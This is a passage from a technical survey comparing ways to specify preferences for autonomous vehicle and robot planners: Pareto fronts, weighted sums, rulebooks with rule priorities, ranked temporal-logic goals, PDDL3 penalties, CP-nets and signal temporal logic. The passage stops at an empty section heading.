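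When a user's preferences are only partly known, a planner can use a method between optimising one fixed utility function and computing the whole Pareto front. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, try to find a small set of plans that is likely to contain one the user wants. They point out that finding even one plan can take a lot of computation, and that a user may not be able to look through a large set.

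If the planner knows nothing about the user's preferences, they have it look for plans that differ from each other. One of their measures of the distance between two plans is the share of actions that appear in only one of them. For example, two plans with three actions each, two of them in common, use four different actions between them and are 0.5 apart. The planner then looks for a set of plans in which every pair is at least a chosen distance apart. For the overtaking car, this would favour a list with b and c over one with c and d, which are nearly the same manoeuvre. But a varied set can still include bad plans, such as the blocked trajectory a, which is also quite different from c.

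If the features the user cares about are known but their exact weights are not, the planner can use a probability distribution over the weights. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with seven plans, each scored by w × time + (1 − w) × cost.

| Plan | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25 | best if w is above 0.77 |
| 2 | 6 | 22 | Pareto-optimal but unsupported |
| 3 | 7 | 15 | best if w is between 0.67 and 0.77 |
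| 4 | 8 | 20 | dominated by plan 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | Pareto-optimal but unsupported |
| 6 | 11 | 14 | dominated by plan 5 |
| 7 | 12 | 5 | best if w is below 0.67 |

They judge a list by the user's expected score after picking the best plan on it. If every w is equally likely, a list with only plan 7 has an expected score of 8.50. Adding plan 1 lowers it to 7.36, and adding plan 3 as well lowers it only to 7.32, so two plans do nearly as well as three. For a business traveller who cares much more about time, with w certainly above 0.8, plan 1 is enough.

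This calculation assumes that the user's preferences follow a weighted sum, so plans 2 and 5 never improve the list. A user who can spend at most 10 units of time and 12 units of money needs plan 5, which the list would not include.

### The overtaking car again

In the overtaking example, the product order removes only d. The blocked trajectory a stays on the Pareto front only because it is the shortest. A convex coverage set also contains it, since it is optimal under a weighted sum with a high enough penalty per metre.

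The main objection to the Pareto front in safety-critical planning is that the product order treats all rules alike, so it cannot rank one rule above another. For example, suppose one plan hits a pedestrian and arrives after 60.0 seconds, and another hits nobody and arrives after 60.1 seconds. Both are Pareto-optimal, even though almost everyone who might choose between them already knows that the second is better.

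Adding rules tends to make the problem worse. If the engineers add a comfort rule and d is slightly smoother than c, all four trajectories are Pareto-optimal. A specification with dozens of rules may eliminate very few trajectories, and the program that makes the final choice on the road then has to do almost all of the ranking. It needs weights or priorities for this, which again raises questions about who sets them.

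### Adding hard constraints first

Supporters of the Pareto front can reply that engineers should remove unacceptable plans before computing it. Requiring that the car not end up blocked excludes a. Of the remaining trajectories, b and c are non-dominated under the product order, as they are under the priority order of Censi and colleagues.

A planner can also find unsupported points by using constraints. In the ε-constraint method, it minimises one violation and keeps the others below chosen limits. If it minimises the first violation in the three-plan example while keeping the second at 7 or less, it finds (6, 6). Wilde and colleagues note that the results of a related method depend on how finely the engineer divides the possible limits, and that checking whether a plan is Pareto-optimal can take several optimisation runs.

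A hard constraint already expresses a priority. Roijers and colleagues explain that any policy that breaks a constraint is worse than any policy that meets them all, however well it does on the other objectives. Constraints therefore give the engineer two levels of importance, which may be enough when there is always a plan that meets every constraint.

Constraints are not enough when no plan meets them, because they give the planner no way to choose the least bad plan. This happens if the car must obey the first three rules of the overtaking example, or if it must avoid a collision when it can no longer stop.

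The usual solution is to relax the constraints. This is simple with a single constraint, because the planner can first minimise the violation and then consider the other objectives. If there are several, someone has to decide which one the car should break first. In the overtaking example, this means choosing between b and c, and the product order does not help. The engineers have to rank the rules or set exchange rates between them.

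## The case for a priority order over rules

Engineers who rank rules only have to say which of two rules matters more, not how many metres of detour a lane crossing is worth. If they can't decide, they can leave the pair unranked. Censi and colleagues developed the rulebook on this principle for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by Aptiv.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes minimum-violation synthesis, in which the planner minimises the penalties assigned to breaking each rule. Wongpiromsarn explains that earlier work of this kind required a complete ranking of the rules and measured every violation by how long it lasted. A rulebook lets each rule have its own measure, such as the energy of a collision, and it can leave some pairs of rules unranked.

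### What a rulebook contains

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a pre-order of priority on them. Any two rules therefore have one of three relations, and Wongpiromsarn gives an example of each. Avoiding collisions has strict priority over using turn signals correctly. The safety of property and the safety of animals are incomparable. Staying within the drivable area and respecting the lane direction have equal rank.

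In 2019, nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules for a limited operating area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare cases such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen ordered groups. They considered only the top priority, human safety, to be settled.

### From ranked rules to ranked outcomes

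The priorities induce an order on outcomes in which x ≲ y if and only if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some rule r′ of strictly higher priority than r has r′(x) < r′(y).

If x does worse than y on a rule, it has to make up for that loss with a gain on a more important rule. Gains on rules of lower, equal or incomparable rank don't count. A single gain can make up for any number of losses on less important rules, however large.

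Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues give an example with three rules, in which the first outranks the other two and those two are incomparable. An outcome with violation scores (1, 3, 4) is strictly better than one with (2, 4, 1), because its better score on the first rule outweighs its worse score on the third. If the first outcome's score on the top rule rises from 1 to 2, the outcomes tie on that rule. Each is then better on one of the other two rules, so the outcomes are incomparable.

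The definition depends only on which of two scores on the same rule is smaller, not on the size of the difference. Measuring length in centimetres therefore doesn't change the ranking, whereas with the weighted sum it made the car take the blocked path. The disadvantage is that priorities can't specify how much of one concern to give up for another. An engineer who would accept a 5 cm lane crossing, but not a 1 m crossing, for an extra metre of clearance has to combine the two concerns in a single rule.

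### Why the order has no cycles

Censi and colleagues prove that a rulebook never produces cyclic preferences, because the relation it induces is always a pre-order. The relation is reflexive because no outcome violates a rule more than that same outcome does. Transitivity is harder to prove.

Suppose x ≲ y and y ≲ z, and x violates some rule r more than z does. To show that x ≲ z, we need a rule above r that x violates less than z. A slightly shortened version of their proof finds it by climbing the ranking:

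1. Since r(x) > r(z), either r(x) > r(y) or r(y) > r(z). If r(x) > r(y), go to step 2 with r as the current rule. Otherwise, go to step 3 with r as the current rule.
2. Here x violates the current rule more than y does. Because x ≲ y, there is a higher rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y). If r′(y) ≤ r′(z), then r′(x) < r′(z), and r′ is the rule we need. If not, y violates r′ more than z does, so make r′ the current rule and go to step 3.
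3. Here y violates the current rule more than z does. Because y ≲ z, there is a higher rule r′ with r′(y) < r′(z). If r′(x) ≤ r′(y), then r′(x) < r′(z), and r′ is the rule we need. If not, x violates r′ more than y does, so make r′ the current rule and go back to step 2.

Each new rule strictly outranks the previous one, so the search never visits the same rule twice. There are finitely many rules, so the search has to stop, and it stops only when it has found the rule we need.

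For example, let the rules be collision, clearance and comfort, from most to least important, and let x score (0, 1, 2), y score (0, 2, 1) and z score (1, 1, 1), where lower scores are better. On comfort, x does worse than both y and z. It still ranks above y because it does better on clearance, which is more important. It ties with z on clearance, so the search moves up to collision, where x ranks above z because it scores 0 and z scores 1.

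With infinitely many rules the proof can fail, because its search for a higher-priority rule may never end. Suppose the rules are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on in increasing order of priority, and lower scores are better. On every odd-numbered rule x, y and z score 1, 2 and 1, and on every even-numbered rule they score 1, 0 and 1, except that x scores 1.5 on rule 1. Whenever x does worse than y on a rule, it does better on the next one, so x ≲ y. Similarly, y ≲ z. But x does worse than z on rule 1 and ties with it on every other rule, so x ≲ z is false.

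Censi and colleagues also prove that two outcomes are equally good only if they have the same score on every rule. Suppose x ≲ y and y ≲ x, but their scores differ on at least one rule. Among the rules where they differ, pick one that has no other such rule above it. The outcome that does worse on this rule can be at least as good as the other only if it does better on a higher rule, but the two tie on all higher rules. This is a contradiction, so the scores can't differ.

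A rulebook therefore can't rank trajectories b and c in the overtaking example as equally good, since one crosses the line and the other doesn't. It can only rank one above the other or leave them incomparable. Even a millimetre of extra length breaks a tie, unless the engineer chooses a measure that ignores such small differences.

### The lexicographic and product orders as special cases

When every pair of rules has a strict priority, the order over outcomes is lexicographic. Of two outcomes, the preferred one scores better on the most important rule where their scores differ. Its gain on that rule makes up for any losses on less important rules, and nothing makes up for the other outcome's loss because the two tie on every more important rule.

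If no rule has strict priority over any other, a smaller violation of one rule can never make up for a larger violation of another, so x ≲ y holds only if x violates no rule more than y does. This is the product order, and its non-dominated outcomes form the Pareto front.

Specifications with ordered groups of rules fall in between. If the rules within each group have equal rank, the planner finds the highest group in which two outcomes differ and applies the product order there. If each outcome does better on some rule in that group, the two are incomparable, regardless of how they compare in lower groups. A long specification, such as one with 200 rules in a dozen groups, could therefore leave many pairs of outcomes incomparable even if its groups form a single ranking.

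### Does equal rank mean a weighted sum?

If all the rules have equal rank, none has strict priority over another, so by definition the induced order is the product order. Wongpiromsarn therefore isn't quite right to say that weighted approaches correspond to rules of equal importance, a statement she repeats in her paper on optimal control.

If two rules have equal rank, plans with violations of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) are all incomparable, whereas a sum with equal weights ranks the (6, 6) plan last.

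A weighted sum appears only when the engineer aggregates rules of equal rank, replacing them with one rule that rises strictly with each of them. Censi and colleagues allow any such function, including sums with positive weights. They also allow the weighted maximum plus a small multiple of the sum. With equal weights, this function ranks the middle plan first. Rules of equal rank can therefore give opposite rankings of the same three plans, depending on which function the engineer chooses.

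One of their experiments illustrates the same point. A car has to change lanes before an intersection, and a parked vehicle is in the way. One rule penalises changing lanes too close to the intersection, and another of equal rank penalises turning away from the lane's direction. When the two rules are combined into a weighted sum, the best trajectory depends on the weight of the turning rule, which the ranking does not determine.

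Wongpiromsarn's statement is correct if it means that someone who adds up violations treats the rules as equal in rank and also chooses exchange rates between them. Those rates are additional information and need their own justification.

### Equal rank and incomparability

The order on outcomes depends only on which rules have strict priority over which. A rulebook with just two rules therefore gives the product order whether the rules have equal rank or are incomparable.

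A third rule can affect how two trajectories compare. Suppose lane keeping has priority over length, and the specification doesn't directly rank clearance against length. One trajectory is 51 m long and passes 20 cm too close to an obstacle. Another is 60 m long and leaves enough clearance. Both stay in their lane.

If clearance ranks equally with lane keeping, then by transitivity it also has priority over length, so the longer trajectory is better. If clearance and lane keeping are incomparable, no priority between clearance and length follows, and the two trajectories are incomparable.

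Giving rules equal rank also commits engineers to treating them as equally important. They can later aggregate the rules into one, but they can't rank one above another, because a priority refinement, as Censi and colleagues define it, has to keep the tie. Leaving rules incomparable keeps the decision open, so engineers can later rank them in either direction or give them equal rank.

The ban on splitting a tie between rules does more to preserve the stated priorities than to preserve the ranking of outcomes. Splitting a tie would add a strict priority without removing any. Every gain that made up for a loss before would still do so, and every strict preference between outcomes would remain.

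### Every non-dominated outcome is Pareto-optimal

A rulebook can't select a plan that the Pareto front excludes if both use the same rules.

If an outcome y is not Pareto-optimal, some available outcome x violates no rule more than y does and violates at least one rule less. Since x has no losses to make up for, x ≲ y. Their scores differ on some rule, so they aren't equally good, and x must be strictly better. Therefore y is also dominated under the rulebook, which means that any outcome non-dominated under the rulebook must be Pareto-optimal.

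A Pareto-optimal plan is not always optimal under a rulebook. The blocked trajectory a is Pareto-optimal, but it ranks below b under a rulebook that places blockage above length. Similarly, a rulebook with collisions at the top rules out the Pareto-optimal plan that hits a pedestrian to save 0.1 seconds.

If there are finitely many plans, at least one is non-dominated under the rulebook. Starting from any plan, the planner can move to a strictly better one as long as one exists. Without cycles, it never returns to an earlier plan, so it must eventually stop at a non-dominated one.

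### The verdict on the overtaking car

In Censi and colleagues' rulebook for the overtaking car, blockage ranks highest, length ranks lowest, and lane crossing and clearance are incomparable. The table shows the result of applying the definition to each pair of trajectories.

| Pair | The first does worse on | The second does worse on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| b and a | length | blockage | b is better |
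| c and a | lane crossing, length | blockage, clearance | c is better |
| d and a | lane crossing, length | blockage, clearance | d is better |
| c and d | nothing | length | c is better |
| b and c | clearance | lane crossing, length | incomparable |
| b and d | clearance | lane crossing, length | incomparable |

Trajectories b, c and d beat a because their gain on blockage outweighs all their losses on the lower rules. Trajectory c also beats d, so only b and c remain.

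A hard constraint against being blocked gives the same two trajectories, but no plan meets it if the whole road is blocked. Under the rulebook, all plans can then tie on blockage, and the planner compares them on the remaining rules.

(The authors describe the gap between b and c as freedom for the implementer in details of behaviour "that we do not care about". Passing too close to an obstacle and crossing a line are hardly details that people don't care about. The gap is easier to defend as a question the specification leaves for someone else to decide.)

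### When every option is bad

In Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, Wongpiromsarn argues that safety should be a hard limit that the system never crosses, but she also criticises hard constraints because they give no guidance when no plan can meet them. A rulebook doesn't provide a hard limit, because the car will still choose a plan when every plan leads to a collision. Its advantage is that the top rule keeps its priority even when the car has to break it.

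A priority order over rules works only if the violation measures are graded. Suppose the collision rule scores 1 for any collision and 0 otherwise. In an emergency where every plan ends in a collision, all plans tie on that rule, and the choice depends on the lower-priority rules. If one of those penalises hard braking as uncomfortable, the car may hit someone without braking hard. With a graded measure, such as the kinetic energy transferred to people, the plans still score differently on the top rule, and the car brakes.

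Graded measures can cause the opposite problem. If the score at the top can take any value, two plans will rarely tie exactly, and the rules below will rarely matter. Censi and colleagues avoided this in their overtaking experiment by defining the clearance violation as

κ(x) = max(0, C₀ − l),

where l is the smallest sideways distance between the car's path and the parked vehicle, and C₀ is the required distance. Every path that keeps the required distance scores 0, so the rules below can choose among them. Paths that come closer get a worse score with every centimetre. When clearance had priority over lane keeping, the planner crossed the lane boundary. With the priorities reversed, it stayed in the lane and passed too close.

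Engineers can also change how a car responds to an emergency by splitting a rule in two. In an experiment with two oncoming vehicles, Censi and colleagues separated collisions that would be the car's fault from those that someone else caused, and gave priority to avoiding the first kind. The car then stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic instead of swerving.

People can easily see which priority changed the choice, so they can debate the decision, but the decision may still be wrong. With this ranking, the car would accept a violent collision that someone else caused rather than a gentle one that was its own fault.

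### How a short specification can bind

Suppose a regulator publishes only one priority, that harm to people outranks every other rule. Then a plan with a lower harm score is strictly better than one with a higher score, however they compare on the other rules. Every non-dominated plan therefore has the lowest harm score available. The regulator does not need to rank the other rules against each other to get this result.

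Manufacturers can rank the goals that the law leaves unranked. Slutsky, a mathematician and co-author of the rulebook work, gives the example of a law that puts avoiding harm to humans or property first but does not rank staying in the lane against keeping away from the kerb. Iowa State University reports that he would let each manufacturer rank those two goals as it likes, provided both stay below the legal priority. If the manufacturer only refines the regulator's order, the car's best plan is also non-dominated under the regulator's version.

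This argument holds only if the regulator fixes how to measure harm as well as its rank, and manufacturers put their own rules below all the official ones. A manufacturer that chooses the measure can change which plans have the lowest score. An added rule can undo an official preference even if it is incomparable with the official rules, meaning it is ranked neither above nor below them. Censi and colleagues show this with a rulebook that contains a single rule u, under which x is strictly better than y if it does better on u. If someone adds an incomparable rule on which y does better, x and y become incomparable, and the car may choose y.

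Censi and colleagues use similar reasoning to support learning some rules from data. They suggest adapting the required clearance C₀ to local driving habits, and they claim that the safety rules at the top prevent this from ever compromising safety, even if the data are malicious. Rules lower down can't make the planner accept a worse score on the top rule when a better one is available, but this guarantee covers only the scores that the planner calculates. If the planner fails to predict that a pedestrian will step into the road, its harm score is wrong. Clearance gives some protection against such mistakes, so malicious data about it could still make the car less safe.

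A rulebook also limits how anyone can criticise a choice after an accident. Suppose the car chose a non-dominated plan, and a critic points to another plan that does better on some rule r. Wongpiromsarn shows that the critic's plan must do worse on some rule that isn't below r. If it did worse only on rules below r, its gain on r would outweigh those losses, and it would dominate the chosen plan. She proves this for risk scores, but the same reasoning applies to known outcomes.

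For example, if the car takes c and crosses the line, a critic can object that b would have stayed in the lane. The manufacturer can answer that b would have passed too close to the obstacle, and that the official order doesn't rank lane keeping above clearance. The critic can still dispute the order or the predictions. If the car had taken a, the manufacturer would have no such answer, because a is better than b only on length, which ranks below blockage. Wongpiromsarn expects engineers, regulators and courts to use rulebooks to check whether a vehicle followed the stated priorities.

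### Rulebooks as a common format

In February 2026, Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli published *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks* in IEEE Transactions on Robotics. According to Wongpiromsarn's summary, the paper proves that any rulebook has a refinement whose priorities form a total order, so engineers can publish an incomplete ranking and still give the planner a complete one.

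The paper also shows that, when there is no uncertainty, rulebooks generalise planning with temporal logic and control by optimisation. For example, a planner that minimises a single cost function uses a rulebook with one rule. A planner with a constraint and an objective uses two rules, and the rule that measures violation of the constraint ranks above the objective. A requirement in temporal logic can become a rule that scores 0 if the robot meets the requirement and 1 if it doesn't.

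Rulebooks are general enough that a supporter of scalar utility can write one too, by putting the whole utility calculation into one rule. The case for several ranked rules therefore has to come from the advantages of stating priorities separately, such as letting a regulator set some of them and a court check them.

The third contribution is a set of algorithms that compute plans from a rulebook. Iowa State University quotes Wongpiromsarn as saying that in tests they outperformed standard planning methods in situations where those methods break down. However, Wongpiromsarn explains that the algorithms need the violation score of a drive to be the sum of the scores of its parts. Time above the speed limit meets this condition, but that time multiplied by the largest excess does not, nor does the furthest distance the car strays from its lane. A rulebook can use the last two measures to rank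 finished drives, but to plan with these algorithms, an engineer has to choose a different measure or add information to the state.

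## Preference orders stated over temporal goals

A rulebook starts from rules that measure how badly a trajectory does. For a robot running errands, people may find it easier to describe acceptable results and say which they prefer. Jie Fu, Abhishek Kulkarni, Hazhar Rahmani and co-authors have developed a way to do this. People write goals in temporal logic and rank them, and a program derives a preference order over whole trajectories.

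The ranking of goals may be incomplete. *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) points out that asking a user to compare every pair of outcomes is impractical when there are many of them. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to act on part of the user's preferences because it has lost contact with its server.

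### Two formulas in temporal logic

Temporal logic treats a trajectory as a sequence of moments, with certain facts true at each. The formula ◇A, read "eventually A", is true if A holds at some moment. The formula ¬B U C, read "not B until C", is true if C holds at some moment and B holds at no earlier moment. If B and C mean that a vehicle is in region B or region C, this formula requires the vehicle to reach C. To forbid entering B before C without requiring the vehicle to reach C, one can write (¬B U C) ∨ □¬B, where ∨ means "or" and □ means "always". This formula is also true if the vehicle never enters B.

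Temporal goal formulas can distinguish trajectories that end in the same situation. In *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024) describe a bee robot that pollinates a garden on a limited battery. Tulips don't live as long as the garden's daisies and orchids, so the owner most wants the robot to pollinate tulips first and then another kind. Pollinating daisies and then tulips leaves the same flowers pollinated as tulips and then daisies, but the owner likes it less.

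Kulkarni and Fu's version covers only goals that stay achieved once a vehicle achieves them, such as "eventually A". It excludes "always avoid B" because the vehicle might still enter B later. The 2024 version assumes that every trajectory ends, so it can include "always" goals. Vehicles need these goals because many traffic rules are prohibitions.

### From ranked goals to ranked trajectories

One trajectory can satisfy several goals. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner would rather have a clean living room than a clean bedroom. If the battery lasts, the robot can clean both. To compare two trajectories, a program therefore has to compare two sets of goals. Rahmani and colleagues do this in three steps:

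1. Collect all the goals that the trajectory satisfies. If some trajectories satisfy none, add "none of the other goals" as a goal and rank it too.
2. Drop every goal that ranks below another goal in the collection. The rest are the most-preferred satisfied goals, written M(x) for a trajectory x. No two of them are comparable. (If the user considers two goals equally good, the program first merges them into one goal, "either of the two".)
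3. Let x ≲ y if every goal in M(x) is at least as good as some goal in M(y).

This relation is a pre-order. If x ≲ y and y ≲ z, then each goal in M(x) is at least as good as some goal in M(y), which is at least as good as some goal in M(z), so x ≲ z.

In an example from Kulkarni and Fu, a robot has three goals, which are to visit regions A, B and E. Visiting either B or E is better than visiting A, but B and E are incomparable. If "visit none of them" is added in last place, the trajectories fall into five groups under the 2024 definition.

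| Regions visited | Most-preferred satisfied goals | Strictly better than |
|---|---|---|
| B, with or without A | B | both B and E, only A, none |
| E, with or without A | E | both B and E, only A, none |
| both B and E, with or without A | B and E | only A, none |
| only A | A | none |
| none | "none" | nothing |

The definition ranks visiting both B and E strictly below visiting just one of them, which few users would want. Visiting B alone is at least as good as visiting both, because its only goal, B, also appears in the other set. The reverse fails because E is not at least as good as B. A planner that followed this order would avoid a second visit even if it required no extra resources.

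The user can prevent this by adding the goal "visit both B and E" and ranking it above the other two, but ten incomparable goals have 1,013 combinations of two or more. It is simpler to reverse the test in step 3, so that x ≲ y if, for every goal in M(y), M(x) contains one that is at least as good. The relation is still a pre-order, and visiting both regions is now preferred to visiting one.

Kulkarni and Fu's earlier definition makes x strictly better than y if some goal in M(x) outranks some goal in M(y) and no goal in M(y) outranks one in M(x). They call the result a pre-order, but it can contain a cycle. Suppose a drone has three parcels to deliver, and for each parcel the customer prefers on-time delivery to late delivery. Nothing else is ranked.

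| Trajectory | Parcel 1 | Parcel 2 | Parcel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | on time | not delivered | late |
| y | late | on time | not delivered |
| z | not delivered | late | on time |

Trajectory x beats y on parcel 1, y beats z on parcel 2, and z beats x on parcel 3. No goal counts against any of these preferences, because the ranking omits undelivered parcels. Under the 2024 definition, the three trajectories are incomparable.

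Under both definitions, a goal has no effect on the ranking once the trajectory satisfies a better one, so visiting A and B ties with visiting B alone. A rulebook that treated each goal as a rule would rank the trajectory that visits both higher. The difference matters for safety requirements because, if "no collision" outranks "stay in lane", all trajectories without a collision tie, even those in which the car leaves its lane. To avoid this, an engineer has to rank "no collision and stay in lane" above "no collision". Ranked temporal goals therefore work best when each goal describes a complete result, and they are awkward for a list of requirements that should all hold if possible.

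### Preference automata

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a sequence one item at a time and changes state as it goes. An automaton for "eventually B" needs only two states, "B not yet visited" and "B visited". A conventional automaton marks some states as accepting, and a trajectory satisfies the goal if it ends in one of them. A preference automaton instead has an order on its states.

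Rahmani and colleagues build one by running the automata for all the goals side by side. In the example, each of the three regions has a two-state automaton, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combined states. The program finds the most-preferred satisfied goals in each state, groups states that have the same set, and orders the groups by the definition above. The eight states form the five groups in the table.

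The program can then compare two trajectories by running each through the automaton and looking up how their final groups compare. Rahmani and Fu (2025) show in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* that this takes time proportional to the lengths of the two trajectories. The automaton can be large, though. Twenty separate "eventually" goals need more than a million states, while the garden example needs only six. When outcomes are uncertain, Rahmani and colleagues use the same automaton to rank policies by stochastic orderings.

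A single number cannot fully represent an order in which some states are incomparable, but it can summarise part of that order. Kulkarni and colleagues give rank 0 to all states with no better alternative, remove them, give rank 1 to the remaining states that now have no better alternative, and so on. A strictly better state always has a lower rank, but the converse doesn't always hold. For example, if p is better than q and r is incomparable with both, p and r have rank 0 and q has rank 1, even though r is not better than q.

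Users who don't want to write formulas can compare sample trajectories instead. For each pair, they say whether one is better, both are equally good or the two are incomparable. Rahmani and Fu give an algorithm that recovers the smallest correct automaton if the sample contains certain informative comparisons. For an arbitrary sample, deciding whether any automaton with at most k states fits the answers is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

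A preference automaton can distinguish only as many levels of quality as it has groups. It therefore can't express "the sooner the ship reaches port, the better" for voyages of unbounded length, since every arrival time would need its own group. An automaton that reads two trajectories in step can express this preference by checking in which one the ship arrives first. *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* (2025) studies relations of this type on infinite trajectories. These include lexicographic orders on several goals and orders that count how many goals a trajectory satisfies, but not comparisons of long-run average scores. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) places no further conditions on the relations, so they need not be transitive.

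### PDDL3 and penalties for missed goals

Planning researchers could state preferences over temporal goals long before preference automata were introduced. PDDL is the standard language for describing problems in the International Planning Competition. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended it with conditions such as "always", "sometime", "at most once" and "sometime before", which a user can mark as preferences. A plan may violate a preference, but it then incurs a penalty.

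In one of Gerevini and Long's examples, the penalties for violating preferences p1, p2 and p3 are 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates p1 and p3 has a total penalty of 11, and a plan that violates p2 and p3 has a total of 6, so the second plan is better. Gerevini and Long considered ranking preferences without numbers but chose penalties for this version for simplicity.

The wording of a preference affects how many violations the planner counts. If the preference is that all tourists visit Paris at some point, the plan has one violation whether one tourist misses Paris or twenty do. If each tourist has a separate preference, twenty missed visits count as twenty violations. In both cases the language records only whether the plan satisfies each preference, not how close it comes.

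PDDL3 can express many more trade-offs than a ranking of goals. A user can say that one unit of fuel is worth ten missed visits, or add a preference for visiting B and E together. To compare two finished plans, a program checks each preference and adds up the penalties. But the total is a single number, so no two plans can be incomparable, and a user who doesn't know the right penalty still has to enter one.

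Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, prove that soft goals on the final state can be expressed as ordinary action costs. Their method adds a stage to the end of the plan. For each soft goal, the planner must either "collect" it, which is free but possible only if the plan has achieved it, or "forgo" it, which costs as much as the goal is worth. Suppose two goals are worth 10 and 4. A plan that costs 3 and achieves only the first has a utility of 10 − 3 = 7 and a new cost of 3 + 4 = 7. A plan that costs 9 and achieves both has a utility of 14 − 9 = 5 and a new cost of 9. The new cost is always 14 minus the utility, so the two problems rank plans identically.

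After this conversion, the best conventional planner solved 78 of 180 problems from the 2008 planning competition, while the best specialised planner solved 71 of them in their original form. Percassi and Gerevini (2019), in *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, extend the approach to preferences about the whole trajectory. PDDL3 preferences with fixed penalties are therefore a convenient way to write a scalar cost, with the same strengths and the same need for exchange rates between preferences.

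### CP-nets and "other things being equal"

CP-nets, which Craig Boutilier and colleagues described in 2004, let people state preferences without numbers. Nguyen and colleagues give the example "Among tickets with the same prices, I prefer airline A to airline B." Each statement compares two values of one variable while everything else stays the same, and the preferred value can depend on other variables.

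Suppose a ship's owner prefers open water to the harbour, other things being equal, and prefers high speed in open water but low speed in the harbour. One outcome is better than another if a series of changes to single variables leads from the worse to the better, and each change is an improvement according to one of these preferences. Here the outcomes, from worst to best, are fast in the harbour, slow in the harbour, slow in open water and fast in open water.

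In this ranking, going at the wrong speed in open water is better than going at the right speed in the harbour. The route takes priority over the speed because the preferred speed depends on the route. The owner never stated this priority, and it is easy to overlook.

If no preference depends on another variable, a CP-net gives only the product order. CP-nets cannot express "staying in lane matters more than a short route", whereas a rulebook can do so with one priority. Kulkarni and Fu also note that CP-nets deal with propositional preferences, which are about which facts hold rather than the order in which events happen. A user could add a variable such as "tulips came first", but would need a separate one for each such condition.

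Comparing two outcomes can be very hard, because the shortest series of improvements may be exponentially long. For CP-nets in general the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder than NP. Fast methods exist for some simple nets, such as those with two-valued variables whose dependencies form a tree. Finding the best conceivable outcome is easy if the dependencies have no cycles, since a program can set each variable to its preferred value in turn. This is less useful to a planner, because there may be no plan that reaches that outcome.

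| Method | What people state | Can outcomes be incomparable? | Work to compare two finished trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked temporal goals | which goals are better | yes | one pass through each, once the automaton exists |
| PDDL3 | a penalty for each missed preference | no | check the preferences and add the penalties |
| CP-nets | preferred values, other things being equal | yes | search for a series of improvements, possibly very long |
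| Rulebook | a measure for each rule, and priorities | yes | compute the scores, then at most n² checks for n rules |

### Measuring how badly a trajectory fails

A temporal goal, like a rule that scores only 0 or 1, does not distinguish minor violations from severe ones. Collisions at 5 km/h and at 50 km/h both violate "never hit anyone", so minimum-violation planning needs a further measure to rank the slower collision as better.

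One remedy is to add intermediate goals, such as "no collision above 10 km/h" and "no collision above 30 km/h", and rank them below "no collision". The order then has four levels, but it still treats collisions at 31 km/h and 50 km/h alike. Another remedy is to penalise substitutions. In *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025), a user can allow the robot to replace part of a task at a stated penalty, such as 5 for getting bread from a different place. The planner can then distinguish small departures from large ones, but the user has to supply the numbers.

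In quantitative temporal logics, the degree of failure is calculated from the formula. The best known is signal temporal logic, whose formulas refer to measured quantities such as distance and speed. Each condition has a margin instead of a value of true or false. The margin is positive if the condition holds with room to spare and negative if it fails. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" the larger.

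For example, the rule "always stay at least 1.5 m from the cyclist" has a margin of distance − 1.5 at each moment. If a car's distances are 2.0, 1.2 and 1.6 m, the margins are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, so the whole drive scores −0.3. A car that comes within 0.5 m scores −1.0. To turn this score ρ into a violation measure for a rulebook, an engineer can use

r(x) = max(0, −ρ(x)).

The two drives then have violations of 0.3 and 1.0, and any drive that keeps the required distance has a violation of 0. This answers the objection that temporal goals don't distinguish a near miss from a serious failure.

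The standard margin depends only on the worst moment, so passing the cyclist at 1.2 m for a tenth of a second scores the same as driving alongside at that distance for ten seconds. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by allowing their rules to use a sum or an integral over time.

Combining different requirements in one formula causes a more serious problem. Suppose the formula also requires the car to stay below 30 km/h. In one plan, the car drives slowly but passes the cyclist at 1.2 m, for a score of −0.3. In another, it keeps 2 m away but reaches 31 km/h, for a score of −1, so the first plan looks better. If the engineer measures speed in metres per second, the second plan's score becomes −0.28 and it looks better instead. The formula contains no weights, but the choice of units determines how much speed counts relative to distance.

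Some versions of the logic make the weights explicit, such as one Rahmani and colleagues cite that attaches weights to the operators to show how important each part of the formula is. An engineer who would rather not set exchange rates between requirements can write a separate formula for each requirement, turn each formula into a rule and rank the rules, so that the units no longer matter.

Some goals have no useful margin. A delivery drone that comes within 5 m of the customer and then flies home with the parcel fails as completely as one that turns back after a kilometre, but a margin based on distance would rank the first much higher.

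## What to do when two outcomes cannot be compared

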